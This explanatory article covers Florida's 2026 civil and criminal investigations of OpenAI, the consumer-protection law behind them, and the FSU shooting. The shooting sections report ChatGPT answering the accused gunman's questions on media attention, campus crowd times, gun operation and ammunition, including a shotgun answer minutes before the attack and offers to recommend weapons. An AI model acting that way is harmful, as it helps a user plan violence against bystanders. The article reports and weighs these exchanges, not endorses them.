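# Florida's April 2026 civil investigation of OpenAI

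## What Florida announced on April 9, 2026

On April 9, 2026, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier announced that his office was investigating OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In a video on X and a short accompanying post, he said that subpoenas (court-enforceable demands for documents or testimony) would follow. He named five concerns: harm to minors, suicide and self-harm, child sexual abuse material (CSAM), the possibility that OpenAI's data and technology were reaching the Chinese Communist Party, and the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University (FSU), in which two people died. The investigation was civil, so it could lead to a lawsuit, penalties or a court order, but not to prison. Within eight weeks the state had also opened a criminal investigation and sued the company.

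### The attorney general and the company

A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer, who represents the state in court and enforces many of its laws, including consumer protection laws. The Florida Attorney General's Office lists both Consumer Protection and Statewide Prosecution among the departments on its *News Releases* page, so the same official can pursue a company through civil lawyers and criminal prosecutors, and Uthmeier did both in OpenAI's case.

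Uthmeier, a Republican, had not yet been elected to the post when he made the video. According to the biographical article *James Uthmeier*, he managed Governor Ron DeSantis's unsuccessful 2024 presidential campaign and took office on February 17, 2025, at age 37, after DeSantis sent the previous attorney general, Ashley Moody, to the US Senate. Eight days later he filed to run for a full term, so he was a candidate with an election seven months away when he made the OpenAI announcement. *Florida attorney general keeps seat he was appointed to, despite scandal* (Payne, 2026) says he had used the office for a series of attention-grabbing moves, including clashes with the National Football League and Planned Parenthood. His candidacy and this record are reasons to read the video's wording closely, but they have no bearing on whether OpenAI broke the law.

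OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It added a for-profit arm in 2019 and finished a larger restructuring in October 2025, which removed the caps on what investors could earn. By April 2026 it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The Florida Attorney General's Office later set out the company's history in its *Complaint* (2026), the 83-page civil complaint of June 1 (the June complaint), which is a hostile source but adequate for basic facts.

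ChatGPT is OpenAI's main consumer product. A user types or speaks a request, or uploads an image, and ChatGPT replies using a large language model, a system trained on huge quantities of text. Anyone can use a limited version for free. Two features described in the June complaint help explain the state's concerns on April 9. Unless a user changes the setting, OpenAI can use conversations to improve the product, so the company holds a great deal of what people tell ChatGPT about their health, money and families. Since 2024, ChatGPT has also had a memory feature that lets it use earlier conversations with the same person, which the state argues draws users further in.

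### Civil and criminal investigations

In a civil investigation of this kind, the attorney general's lawyers look for breaches of consumer law. Florida's main consumer protection statute is the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act (FDUTPA), which prohibits unfair or deceptive conduct in trade. If the lawyers think they have a case, they can sue, and they must then convince a court that their claims are more likely true than not. If a criminal investigation leads to charges, prosecutors must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, and a conviction can mean prison for a person or a fine for a company.

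The same facts can be relevant to both a civil and a criminal investigation. In the case of ChatGPT's conversations with Phoenix Ikner, the accused FSU gunman, a consumer lawyer would ask whether OpenAI had told Floridians that its product was safe while knowing of dangers like this one, and a prosecutor would ask whether OpenAI had helped to commit the crime. When the criminal investigation opened on April 21, the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) cited the Florida rule that a person who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be as responsible for it as the person who commits it.

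In the remarks that news outlets quoted on April 9, Uthmeier spoke of an investigation but did not call it "civil". giga.law's *Florida Attorney General Issues Subpoenas to OpenAI Over Threats* reports that twelve days later he said the earlier probe would continue as a civil investigation alongside the new criminal one. Rohrer (2026), in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, described the sequence slightly differently, as one probe that Uthmeier expanded to look at possible criminal charges. Uthmeier's account of two parallel inquiries fits better with the office's paperwork, since the Office of Statewide Prosecution ran the criminal one.

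### The claims in the video and the post

Townhall (2026), a conservative outlet, quoted the video most fully and also reproduced the whole post. The individual claims differ a good deal in strength.

Uthmeier's first point, about China, was his weakest. He said there were "concerns about whether" OpenAI's data and technologies were falling into the hands of American enemies, and gave the Chinese Communist Party as his example. He did not say who had these concerns or what had prompted them, and he did not claim that any data had reached China. *Florida AG opens probe into OpenAI ahead of potential IPO* (Babu, 2026) paraphrased the concern as being about what *could* fall into those hands, which is weaker still than the wording in Townhall.

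He then said that OpenAI's technology had "been linked to criminal behavior", and listed CSAM, use by child predators, and encouragement of suicide or self-harm. "Linked" is vague. It could mean a conviction, a lawsuit by a grieving family or a newspaper story, which differ greatly in strength as evidence, and Uthmeier named no case in the quoted passage. He also did not limit the suicide claim to children, though CBS News, in *Florida launches investigation into ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, over alleged risks to minors*, reported it as a claim about minors. The inquiry would cover deaths of adults under his wording but not under CBS's.

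Uthmeier hedged about ChatGPT's role in the shooting. Babu and Townhall both quote him as saying that it "may likely have been used to assist the murderer", which leaves unclear whether he meant possibly or probably. WTXL, a television station, transcribed the words as "may also have been used", which suggests only a possibility. In either version, the doubt was about whether ChatGPT had assisted the accused gunman. His use of it had already been reported, and WFSU's *Florida AG Uthmeier announces investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) presented the announcement as following those revelations. Uthmeier probably also called the shooting "recent", though it was almost a year old, because the chat records had just come out.

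In his post on X, Uthmeier demanded answers from OpenAI and wrote that its activities "have hurt kids", put Americans in danger and "facilitated" the shooting at FSU. He stated these harms as fact, although in the video that same morning he said only that ChatGPT had perhaps assisted the gunman. *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Fabbro, 2026), a two-sentence Bloomberg news flash, quoted the post and nothing from the video.

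The video is a better guide than the post to what the office could justifiably say that day. An office that has just opened an investigation has not yet established who facilitated what, and Florida law does not require it to. FDUTPA lets the office issue subpoenas once it has "reason to believe" that someone has broken the act or is breaking it, a much lower standard than it would have to meet to prove the post's claims in court.

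In the rest of the announcement, Uthmeier said in general terms that AI should advance mankind and not lead to "an existential crisis or our ultimate demise". He said that Florida supports innovation, but that companies that endanger children or help America's enemies will answer for it "to the fullest extent". These statements show how he wanted people to see the inquiry, but contain no checkable factual claim about OpenAI.

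### What he left out

WPTV quoted Uthmeier as saying that his office was "formally" launching an investigation and that subpoenas were "forthcoming". In the published quotations, he did not name a statute or say which documents he wanted, what period they should cover or when OpenAI would have to produce them.

Reporters had to infer the investigation's scope, and their accounts differed. CBS News called the full scope unclear, and Jacksonville Today's *Florida's attorney general launches probe into OpenAI* (2026) reported that it was not known. Swift's *Florida launches probe of OpenAI, citing CSAM, other 'evils'* (2026) described a broad investigation into CSAM, national security and the enabling of crime. Townhall listed three issues and omitted suicide. It also named Russia alongside China as a possible recipient of data, although the remarks it quoted mention only the Chinese Communist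 Party.

The office had been far more precise about another technology company three weeks earlier. On March 18 it opened an investigation of Discord, a chat platform popular with teenagers. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Investigation into Discord over Child Safety Concerns* called the inquiry civil and summarised what the office was demanding. The office also put the subpoena itself online. In that document, the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Consumer Protection Subpoena Duces Tecum* (2026), the state:

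- invoked FDUTPA and attached the sections it relied on;
- asked for documents going back to January 1, 2022, including marketing to children, complaints about child safety, the workings of content moderation, and records of harm such as suicide and self-harm;
- set a deadline of 9 a.m. on April 9, 2026, which turned out to be the day of the OpenAI announcement.

The office announced its investigation of OpenAI before issuing the subpoenas. It returned to its usual practice on May 4, when it announced a civil investigation of the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, together with a subpoena.

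The coverage shows no sign that the office put out a press release about OpenAI on April 9. Reuters, CBS News and WFSU all cited the video, and The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Opens Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) cited the video and the post. The office also does not appear to have published a civil subpoena to OpenAI since then. Its April 21 release lists in detail the documents demanded from the company, but those demands came from the criminal prosecutors, and the release does not mention the April 9 inquiry. Neither does the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), the release that accompanied the lawsuit. In the June complaint, the office wrote that it "has investigated the matters alleged", but did not explain at that point what the investigation had involved.

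The public can read what Florida wanted to know from Discord, but for OpenAI it has only a video, a post and a later lawsuit. These don't show whether civil investigators ever asked OpenAI for any documents about China, for example, or what they received if they did.

### OpenAI's reply and the appeal to the legislature

OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters, but a spokesperson said in a statement to CBS News that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, for purposes such as learning new skills and navigating complicated healthcare systems. The spokesperson said that OpenAI was continuing its safety work, that it builds ChatGPT "to understand people's intent and respond in a safe and appropriate way", and that it would cooperate with the investigation.

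In its statement, OpenAI did not respond individually to any of the five concerns. It did not mention the shooting or China, and it did not deny that ChatGPT had harmed children. The figure of 900 million weekly users can also count against OpenAI, because a failure that affected one user in a million would still affect 900 people every week. The promise to cooperate was easy to make before any civil subpoena was public. It did not commit OpenAI to handing over everything the state might ask for, because a company that receives a subpoena under FDUTPA can ask a court to narrow it or set it aside.

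Uthmeier urged Florida's lawmakers to pass safeguards for children quickly and to give his office more power "to fight these evils", Jacksonville Today reported. A bill to regulate AI companies had recently stalled in the state House. He did not specify which powers he wanted, but he presumably did not mean the power to investigate, which his office had just used on Discord. On September 8, he made a more specific request, proposing legislation to create criminal penalties for corporations whose chatbots engage in crimes, as Espy (2026) reported in *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*.

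### Timeline

- **April 9, 2026:** Uthmeier announces the investigation of OpenAI on X and promises subpoenas.
- **April 21, 2026:** He announces a separate criminal investigation over the FSU shooting, as Schneider (2026) reported in *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI*.
- **June 1, 2026:** Florida sues OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in Highlands County.
- **September 28, 2026:** The state asks for an order halting OpenAI's model development, according to Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*.
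- **November 3, 2026:** Uthmeier wins a four-year term, as Brutus and Staletovich (2026) reported in *In Palm Beach County, Republican James Uthmeier celebrates victory*.

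## How a Florida consumer protection investigation works

FDUTPA is a general law on how businesses treat their customers. Florida's legislature passed the core of it in 1973, and two of the court decisions the state now relies on against OpenAI concern car companies. The attorney general's office can use the act to question a company, demand its documents and sue it, but only over conduct the act forbids. Some of what Uthmeier complained of on April 9 does not clearly fall into that category.

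### What the act forbids

The central rule, section 501.204, forbids unfair competition and any unfair, deceptive or unconscionable practice "in the conduct of any trade or commerce" (Florida Senate, *Unlawful acts and practices*, 2025). The act does not define "unfair", "deceptive" or "unconscionable". Courts have supplied the tests, which the Florida Attorney General's Office quoted in the June complaint.

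A practice is **deceptive** if it is "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances", to the consumer's detriment. An omission can be deceptive. A company that advertised a chatbot as safe for teenagers without disclosing serious dangers it knew of would be an obvious target.

A practice can be **unfair** even if nobody lied. Under a 2003 Florida Supreme Court decision, it must offend established public policy and be immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers. In a 2014 case against Porsche, a Florida appeals court applied a stricter test, which required a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that was not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. OpenAI can respond to that last condition by pointing to the hundreds of millions of people who find ChatGPT useful.

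**Unconscionable** is a term from contract law, and it looks like the hardest of these labels to apply to a chatbot. The state has to show both that the customer had no meaningful choice and that the contract's terms unreasonably favored the company. Florida argues that customers lacked a choice because OpenAI's terms of use are take-it-or-leave-it. It argues that the terms were unreasonable because OpenAI misled people about safety and did not build adequate safety features, but those complaints are more about the product and its advertising than about any clause in a contract.

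A company can also violate FDUTPA by breaking another law that prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. Florida bases FDUTPA claims on violations of the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a federal law on collecting personal information from children under 13.

The legislature told courts to give "great weight" to how the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the federal courts interpreted the similar federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices as of July 1, 2017. ChatGPT came out more than five years later, so a Florida judge has very little of this guidance on chatbots, though plenty on advertising.

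The act defines "trade or commerce" broadly to include advertising, offering or providing a good or service, "whether by sale, rental, or otherwise". OpenAI therefore probably can't avoid the act by arguing that many people use ChatGPT for free. The state also says that these users give OpenAI their data in exchange for the service.

### From suspicion to subpoena

Section 501.206 gives the attorney general the power to investigate. The Florida Senate's *Investigative powers of enforcing authority* (2024) contains the full text, and Counsel Stack's *Investigative powers of enforcing authority* (2026) has the same opening wording. The required "reason to believe" can come from consumers' complaints or the office's own inquiries, and the office does not need a judge's permission before it acts. It can then put witnesses under oath, subpoena people or documents, and collect other evidence.

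The reason must concern a violation of FDUTPA, not just harm in general. A suspicion that a foreign government wants OpenAI's technology would not be enough unless the office also suspected an unfair, deceptive or unconscionable practice.

A company that objects to a subpoena can ask a Florida circuit court to modify it or set it aside. It can raise any objection or privilege available in an ordinary civil case, for example that the demand is too broad or covers confidential advice from its lawyers. The subpoena must tell the recipient about the right to challenge it. The company must file its request within five days of service, not counting weekends and legal holidays, or by the date the documents are due (the return date), whichever is later.

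Suppose the office had served OpenAI on Monday, April 13, 2026, with a return date of Tuesday, May 5, giving it about as much time as Discord got. The five working days would end on Monday, April 20, but OpenAI could file its petition at any time before May 5 because the return date is later. If the office had instead demanded the documents by Thursday, April 16, OpenAI could still file its petition until April 20.

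A recipient that files a petition must still comply with the subpoena unless a court orders otherwise. A company that waited until May 4 to object could therefore reach its deadline before a judge had ruled.

### Documents in California, secrecy and refusal

OpenAI's companies have their main offices in San Francisco. Section 501.206 has no procedure for serving a subpoena on a company outside Florida. Under the same section, though, a company with documents in another state can let Florida's investigators examine them there, and the attorney general can ask that state's officials to inspect them on his behalf.

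If a company refuses to comply without a lawful excuse, the office can ask a circuit court to order it to. OpenAI could then dispute whether Florida courts have authority over it. The state argues in its June complaint that they do, because OpenAI has substantial contacts with Florida, including millions of users.

Under the act, anyone who fails to appear to avoid the investigation, or who hides, alters, falsifies or destroys evidence, faces a penalty of up to $5,000, plus attorney's fees and costs. A court order is a much more serious threat than that penalty to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

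Individuals have an extra protection. If an OpenAI employee refused to answer a question because the answer might be incriminating, the office could ask a court to order the employee to answer. Prosecutors could not then use that testimony, or evidence derived from it, against the employee, except in a perjury case. This became a practical concern on April 21, when the same attorney general opened a criminal investigation. Forcing an employee to testify in the civil investigation could have damaged a later prosecution of that person.

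FDUTPA's confidentiality section covers only information that the office gets from other state or federal agencies, which stays confidential if it already was, according to the Florida Senate's *Confidentiality of intelligence or investigative information* (2024). The section does not make what a company hands over confidential, although exemptions elsewhere in Florida's public records law might protect some of it. It also does not require the office to keep its own subpoenas private, as the publication of the Discord subpoena shows.

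### How an inquiry ends

The office can drop an investigation, because the sections on investigations and remedies do not require it to sue or to announce that it has found nothing.

The office can also settle. The Florida Senate's *Remedies of enforcing authority* (2022) describes an "assurance of voluntary compliance", a written promise to obey the act. The office can agree to end the investigation if the company reimburses consumers, pays penalties and legal costs, or changes its practices. The assurance is not evidence that the company broke the law before, but breaking it later counts as initial proof of a violation, which the company would have to rebut. Such an agreement with OpenAI might have covered age checks or safety warnings without any admission about past harm.

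The third way is a lawsuit under section 501.207, which Florida chose on June 1. The office can ask a court to:

- declare that a practice violates the act;
- issue an injunction, a court order that stops the practice;
- award damages on behalf of consumers or government bodies for their actual losses.

The head of the office must review the matter and determine in writing that a suit serves the public interest before the office seeks a declaration or damages. The state said in its June complaint that it had done this. A suit for an injunction alone does not require this determination, and the office can bring any type of suit without first issuing a subpoena.

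Once a case is under way, the judge's powers include freezing assets, striking out contract clauses, restricting a company's future activities and even ordering its dissolution. The judge can also issue injunctions, and Florida has already asked for one. On September 28 it requested a temporary order that would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). An injunction under the act applies throughout Florida by default. The act's section on injunctions does not mention conduct in other states, so an order to a San Francisco company to stop developing models could be disputed.

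Under the act, the state must sue within four years of a violation or within two years of the last payment in the transaction, whichever is later. ChatGPT became public in November 2022, so a suit filed in June 2026 could cover violations from its first day. The act also lets a judge admit some trustworthy second-hand statements that the hearsay rule would normally exclude, if the state gives enough notice and cannot reasonably get better evidence on the point.

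The same section gives OpenAI a partial defense. If the company can show that a violation was a genuine error, and that it had procedures reasonably designed to avoid such errors, the state can recover under that section only whatever OpenAI gained unfairly. OpenAI would presumably offer its safety testing and content filters as those procedures. The state alleges that the testing was rushed, so it would have reason to contest this defense.

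### How the penalty adds up

A court can also impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, under the section reproduced in the Florida Senate's *Civil penalty* (2023). To prove that a violation was willful, it is enough to show that the company should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The section does not explain what counts as one violation, although the total penalty depends almost entirely on how violations are counted.

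A hypothetical company falsely advertises its chatbot as safe for teenagers on one web page for 30 days. During that time, 2,000 Florida teenagers have a total of 100,000 conversations with the chatbot.

| What the court counts as one violation | Number of violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---:|---:|
| The false claim | 1 | $10,000 |
| Each day the claim is online | 30 | $300,000 |
| Each teenager who uses the chatbot | 2,000 | $20 million |
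| Each conversation | 100,000 | $1 billion |

The conduct is the same in every row, yet the largest figure is 100,000 times the smallest. The state would obviously prefer to count users or conversations. The company would reply that it made one decision about one advertisement, and that most of those conversations hurt nobody.

In its June complaint, the state asked for penalties of up to $10,000 per violation and gave no total. It alleged that tens of thousands of children under 13 use ChatGPT in Florida. If a court accepted a figure of 20,000 and treated each child as one willful violation, the maximum penalty would be $200 million. The judge could set a much lower amount, or waive the penalty if OpenAI had already compensated the people it injured.

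The penalty goes into the state's general revenue fund. A family seeking money for its own loss would need damages or reimbursement, which are separate remedies.

### The civil subpoenas to OpenAI

It is not publicly known whether Florida issued the civil subpoenas that Uthmeier promised. Babu reported on April 9 that they would go out shortly. On April 13 a trade publication repeated a report that they were not yet public, which could mean that the office had sent them privately or had not sent them.

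The April 21 subpoenas were part of the separate criminal investigation, according to NBC News' *Florida's attorney general announces criminal investigation into OpenAI*, so they do not settle the question.

The June complaint offers a little indirect evidence of whether the state had subpoenaed documents. The state made its allegations about the defendants' public statements on "personal knowledge" and all others on "information and belief." Many of the footnotes cite news reports and OpenAI's own web pages. This suggests that the state did not need subpoenaed documents to write the complaint, but it may still have had some, because lawyers often hold evidence back at this stage. The state sued only 53 days after the announcement, and on the hypothetical schedule above, OpenAI's documents would have arrived less than four weeks before the lawsuit.

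Other states have disclosed more. In August 2026, the Office of the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued OpenAI a subpoena, now public, that cites the section of Alabama law authorizing the demand and names the OpenAI companies it covers.

It is also unclear which part of Uthmeier's office ran the inquiry. *Florida AG's OpenAI Probe Expands Beyond FSU Shooting Claims* (2026), in the trade publication eWEEK, credited Bloomberg Law with reporting that Florida's "state data privacy unit" was handling it. Fabbro's Bloomberg flash from April 9 mentions neither a unit nor subpoenas, so eWEEK must have been paraphrasing another report. The claim may well be correct, but it is second-hand. eWEEK also inferred from the unit's involvement that the state was using consumer protection law, a good inference in light of the later lawsuit.

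The lawyers who signed the June complaint included the director of the office's Consumer Protection Division and outside lawyers from the firm Keller Postman. Their signatures don't show who investigated in April, or whether the "data privacy unit" was part of that division, separate from it, or just a reporter's description of a team.

### How well the five grounds fit

**Harm to minors** fits consumer protection law best. OpenAI promotes ChatGPT to families, and the state quotes it as claiming that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default". Deception cases normally concern claims of this kind about consumer products. If the claim is false, the state can argue that parents relied on it and their children were harmed as a result. The state can also use the federal privacy law to challenge the collection of data from young children.

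**Suicide and self-harm** fit FDUTPA fairly well when the person harmed was using ChatGPT. The state can argue that OpenAI failed to warn its users, or that its service was unfair because it caused serious injuries they could not reasonably have avoided. OpenAI would probably dispute that ChatGPT caused a particular death and argue that the product's benefits outweigh its risks. Section 501.212 of the act also excludes claims for personal injury or death, so FDUTPA is a poor way to recover damages for a suicide. The state can still argue that the exclusion does not cover penalties and injunctions over misleading safety claims.

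**The FSU shooting** is harder to describe as a consumer injury. The accused gunman was the one using ChatGPT, and the people he is accused of shooting were not harmed as OpenAI's customers. The state therefore has to focus on the product rather than the attack. In the June complaint, it argues that it is unfair to offer a service that readily gives out tips on mass murder, and that OpenAI wrongly told the public the service was safe. A court could accept both points without deciding that ChatGPT helped cause the shooting. The exclusion for injury and death claims is also a problem here.

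Criminal law deals with the person who makes or shares CSAM, who is usually the most direct wrongdoer. The child in the image may never have used ChatGPT. FDUTPA becomes relevant if OpenAI misrepresented its safeguards, or if it offered an image tool with protections so weak that offering it was itself an unfair practice. Either theory would need evidence about OpenAI's own conduct, beyond a list of crimes by its users.

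The concern about **Chinese access** fits consumer protection law worst, at least in the broad form Uthmeier gave it. If OpenAI had promised to protect Floridians' conversations and then let a foreign government obtain them, the broken promise could be deceptive and the poor security could be unfair. But it is hard to see how the theft of an OpenAI model would mislead or injure Florida consumers, though it might be a serious national security problem.

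## The Florida State University shooting and the chat records

The FSU shooting is an awkward fit for consumer law, but it had the most detailed public evidence of any of the grounds for the investigation on April 9. Prosecutors in Tallahassee already had more than a year of the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT and had begun releasing them to reporters.

### The attack and the prosecution

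The shooting took place on April 17, 2025, at the student union on FSU's Tallahassee campus. A Florida Phoenix report carried by Orlando Weekly put the first shot at 11:57 a.m. A campus police officer shot the gunman three minutes later.

Both men who died worked in campus dining. Robert Morales, 57, was a dining coordinator who had been at FSU since 2015. Tiru Chabba, 45, was a married father of two from Greenville, South Carolina, and worked for the food service company Aramark, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.

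Some reports count five injured victims and others six. The difference seems to be one person who was hurt but not shot. A bulletin from the Virginia Fusion Center, an office that shares intelligence among police agencies, said that gunfire wounded five victims and that a sixth was hurt while running away. However, NBC Miami, relaying a police statement that night, reported that gunfire had hit all six. The hospital also reported six gunshot patients, but *Six Wounded in FSU Attack Shot in Face, Torso, Extremities, Doctors Say* (Caputo, 2025) explained that one of them was the gunman.

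The accused, Phoenix Ikner, was a 20-year-old FSU student at the time and is the stepson of a sheriff's deputy. Investigators say he used her former service handgun. Payne (2025) reported that he has pleaded not guilty to two counts of first-degree murder and seven of attempted first-degree murder, and that prosecutors want the death penalty. The seven attempted murder counts match neither figure for the injured, but attempted murder does not require an injury.

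The trial was postponed from November 2025 to March 2026, and then to October 2026. Ikner first appeared before a judge in person on May 26, 2026, where his lawyer asked for more time, according to ClickOrlando's *FSU shooting suspect appears in court for first time* (2026). In September, Chaney (2026) reported in *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay* that the trial is now set for June 2027. No jury has yet decided whether Ikner was the shooter or heard the two sides argue over the chat records.

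### How the chat records came out

Lawyers for Morales's widow, Betty, made the first public claims. In early April 2026 one of them told the Tallahassee Democrat that the shooter had been in "constant communication" with ChatGPT and that it "may have advised" him, according to MCAC's *Lawsuit planned against ChatGPT over alleged link to accused FSU gunman*. By April 12 the lawyers had dropped the "may" and said that ChatGPT had advised the shooter on readying his gun moments before he fired (The Washington Times, 2026).

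In between, reporters had obtained the conversations. The Tallahassee television station WCTV was first. On April 9, the day of Uthmeier's announcement, a second station published extracts from thousands of conversations, which it had obtained through a public records request to the local prosecutor. That report, ClickOrlando's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026), set out Ikner's questions in roughly this order:

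- how the country would react to a shooting at FSU;
- when the last school shooting had happened, and why it was not on television;
- how many victims it usually takes to attract media attention, and whether a particular number at FSU would be enough;
- how certain guns work, and whether school shooters go to maximum-security prisons;
- when the student union was busiest.

Some of ChatGPT's replies were also public that day. ClickOrlando quoted one in which ChatGPT said that a shooting at FSU with the number of victims Ikner had named "would almost certainly receive national media coverage". WCTV had reported others, about crowds at the student union and about the shotgun. Uthmeier could therefore have read some of these replies before he said that ChatGPT had perhaps assisted the gunman. *Uthmeier launches investigation into ChatGPT for role in FSU school shooting* (Caputo, 2026) reports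 that his office would not say that day whether its inquiry was civil or criminal.

A week later, the Florida Phoenix described a much larger set of more than 13,000 messages going back to March 2024. Its account, which Orlando Weekly also published, added exact times. Ikner asked about victims and media attention at 9:27 a.m. on the day of the attack. His last question, at 11:54 a.m., was about operating the shotgun, and ChatGPT answered it in detail three minutes before the first shot.

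Most of the messages had nothing to do with violence. Ikner used ChatGPT almost daily for help with homework, clothes, weight loss and relationships. He also made suicidal statements over a year, said the night before the attack that God had given up on him, and asked several times about Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. Prosecutors have selected a small share of the messages for the murder case. Court filings list more than 200 AI messages in evidence, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026).

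More of ChatGPT's replies became public in May, when Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI. Her complaint quotes ChatGPT on what makes a shooting national news, when the student union is busy, and ammunition. In the ammunition exchange, ChatGPT warned that what Ikner was asking about could be dangerous, then mentioned a product that would avoid the problem.

The Florida Attorney General's Office took these quotations from Joshi's complaint and cited it in its own complaint in June, even though Uthmeier had said six weeks earlier that his prosecutors had reviewed the chat logs themselves. The office may have wanted to keep material from the criminal investigation out of the civil case.

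The state's version also differs from the press reports. The state says Ikner asked "how many people he'd need to kill to become notorious", while reporters quoted him asking how many victims it usually takes to get into the media. The state's paraphrase therefore adds an intention to kill to the question. The state also alleges that ChatGPT explained the handgun to Ikner minutes before the attack, while the Phoenix reports that it explained the shotgun then and the handgun earlier that morning.

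The third difference is the order of the questions. In the June complaint, Ikner discusses crowds and ammunition before he asks what would happen if there were a mass shooting at FSU. In ClickOrlando's account, he asks about a shooting at FSU first. Both could be right if he asked more than once. The order matters because any student might ask when the student union is busy, but the question is more worrying from someone who has just asked about a shooting on the same campus.

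### Which families had sued

No victim's family appears to have sued OpenAI by April 9. The confusion over this comes from reports such as LegalReader's *Family of FSU Shooting Victims to Sue ChatGPT* (2026), which said that the Morales family's lawyers were planning a lawsuit and then, in the next paragraph, that they had filed it. LegalReader credited WCTV, but WCTV's *Alleged Florida State shooter used ChatGPT to plan attack, victim’s attorneys claim* mentions only a plan to file. On April 9, ClickOrlando reported that the family still planned to sue, and Orlando Weekly reported the same in May. In June, WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* listed the cases against OpenAI and included one FSU victim's family, which must be Chabba's. Later coverage shows no sign of a Morales lawsuit.

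Joshi filed *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* in federal court in Tallahassee on May 10. She accuses OpenAI of negligence, defective design, failure to warn, battery and wrongful death. Her lawyers call ChatGPT Ikner's "co-conspirator" and argue that OpenAI should have built a product that pushed back harder. CyberScoop's *Family of FSU shooting victim sues OpenAI Foundation for negligence* reported that she also alleges a direct causal connection between ChatGPT's conduct and the deaths, and argues that the conversations taken together gave cause for concern even if single messages did not.

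OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case. It argues that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Joshi has replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The judge does not appear to have ruled.

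A survivor, Reese Gourley, also sued OpenAI in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*). That case is in federal court too, and names more than a dozen affiliated companies alongside OpenAI (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

To win damages, Joshi has to connect ChatGPT to her husband's death. Florida's consumer claim does not depend on that link.

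### "Factual responses" or advice

Part of OpenAI's defense concerns what it did after the attack. The company said in its statement to the Phoenix that after learning of the shooting in late April 2025, it identified an account it believed to be the suspect's and "proactively" gave the information to law enforcement. It did not answer questions about how its reporting system works or when it contacted the police.

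This is good evidence that OpenAI cooperated, but not that its safeguards worked, because two people were already dead. The statement also does not establish whether any automated system or employee had flagged the account before the shooting. If one had, OpenAI would find it much harder to argue that it could not have known.

On April 21, OpenAI spokeswoman Kate Waters said that ChatGPT had given "factual responses" containing information widely available from public sources, and that it "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity" (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*). Another spokesman repeated this almost word for word after Joshi sued.

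Florida describes the same replies as advice. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to prosecutors, ChatGPT advised Ikner on the place and time that would put the most people in danger and on his choice of gun and ammunition. SAN's *Florida suspects ChatGPT had a hand in the deadly FSU shooting* quotes Uthmeier as saying on April 21, "We cannot have AI bots that are advising others on how to kill others."

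Whether ChatGPT "advised" Ikner is disputed. According to PBS, authorities said Ikner learned from ChatGPT that an attack can get more attention if children are involved. In the reply quoted in Joshi's complaint, ChatGPT listed an elementary school among the circumstances that affect news coverage but did not recommend attacking one. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) objected to "advised" on this ground, arguing that ChatGPT had given neutral information in response to questions that did not obviously come from a would-be murderer.

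That is a fair description of some replies, but not all. Mentioning a product that would get around an ammunition problem goes beyond reciting facts, since it helps the user do what he seems to want. In another exchange, ChatGPT asked Ikner, "Want to tell me more about what you're planning on using it for?" and then offered to recommend a suitable gun or ammunition. A shop assistant might say the same to a hunter, and nothing in the question suggests that ChatGPT was encouraging violence. But offering a personal recommendation is giving advice in the ordinary sense.

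Reason also claims that the questions did not look murderous. That is reasonable for a question about a gun's controls on its own, but much harder to accept for the whole morning's conversation, in which Ikner named a campus, asked how many victims there would make the news, and asked when a building on that campus was busiest.

### Did ChatGPT make a difference?

The records are strong evidence of what information Ikner received and when, but much weaker evidence that he needed it. He was a student at FSU and may well have known when the student union filled up, and he could have looked up most of the rest. OpenAI's point about public sources suggests that the attack could have gone ahead without ChatGPT. But ChatGPT could still have helped him by giving him information that was available elsewhere.

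The reply about crowds that the state chose to quote concerns an evening event on a different day of the week, so it does not help explain an attack at noon on a Thursday. The reply that WCTV found is far better evidence for the state, because the hours it gave included the time of the attack.

The 11:54 exchange is the most striking in the record, but it may have contributed little to the deaths because it concerned the shotgun, and the state alleges that Ikner killed both men with the handgun. ClickOrlando reported that, according to investigators, he used both weapons. The earlier replies about the handgun could matter more, although they get less attention. A court would need evidence from outside the chats, such as his other searches and how much he already knew about guns, to know whether Ikner relied on either set of replies.

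The replies about media coverage could have worked differently, by affecting his desire to carry out a shooting and not just his ability. If he wanted attention, he could have learned from ChatGPT's answer that he would get it. But he had raised the idea of a shooting at FSU himself, and almost anyone could have guessed the answer.

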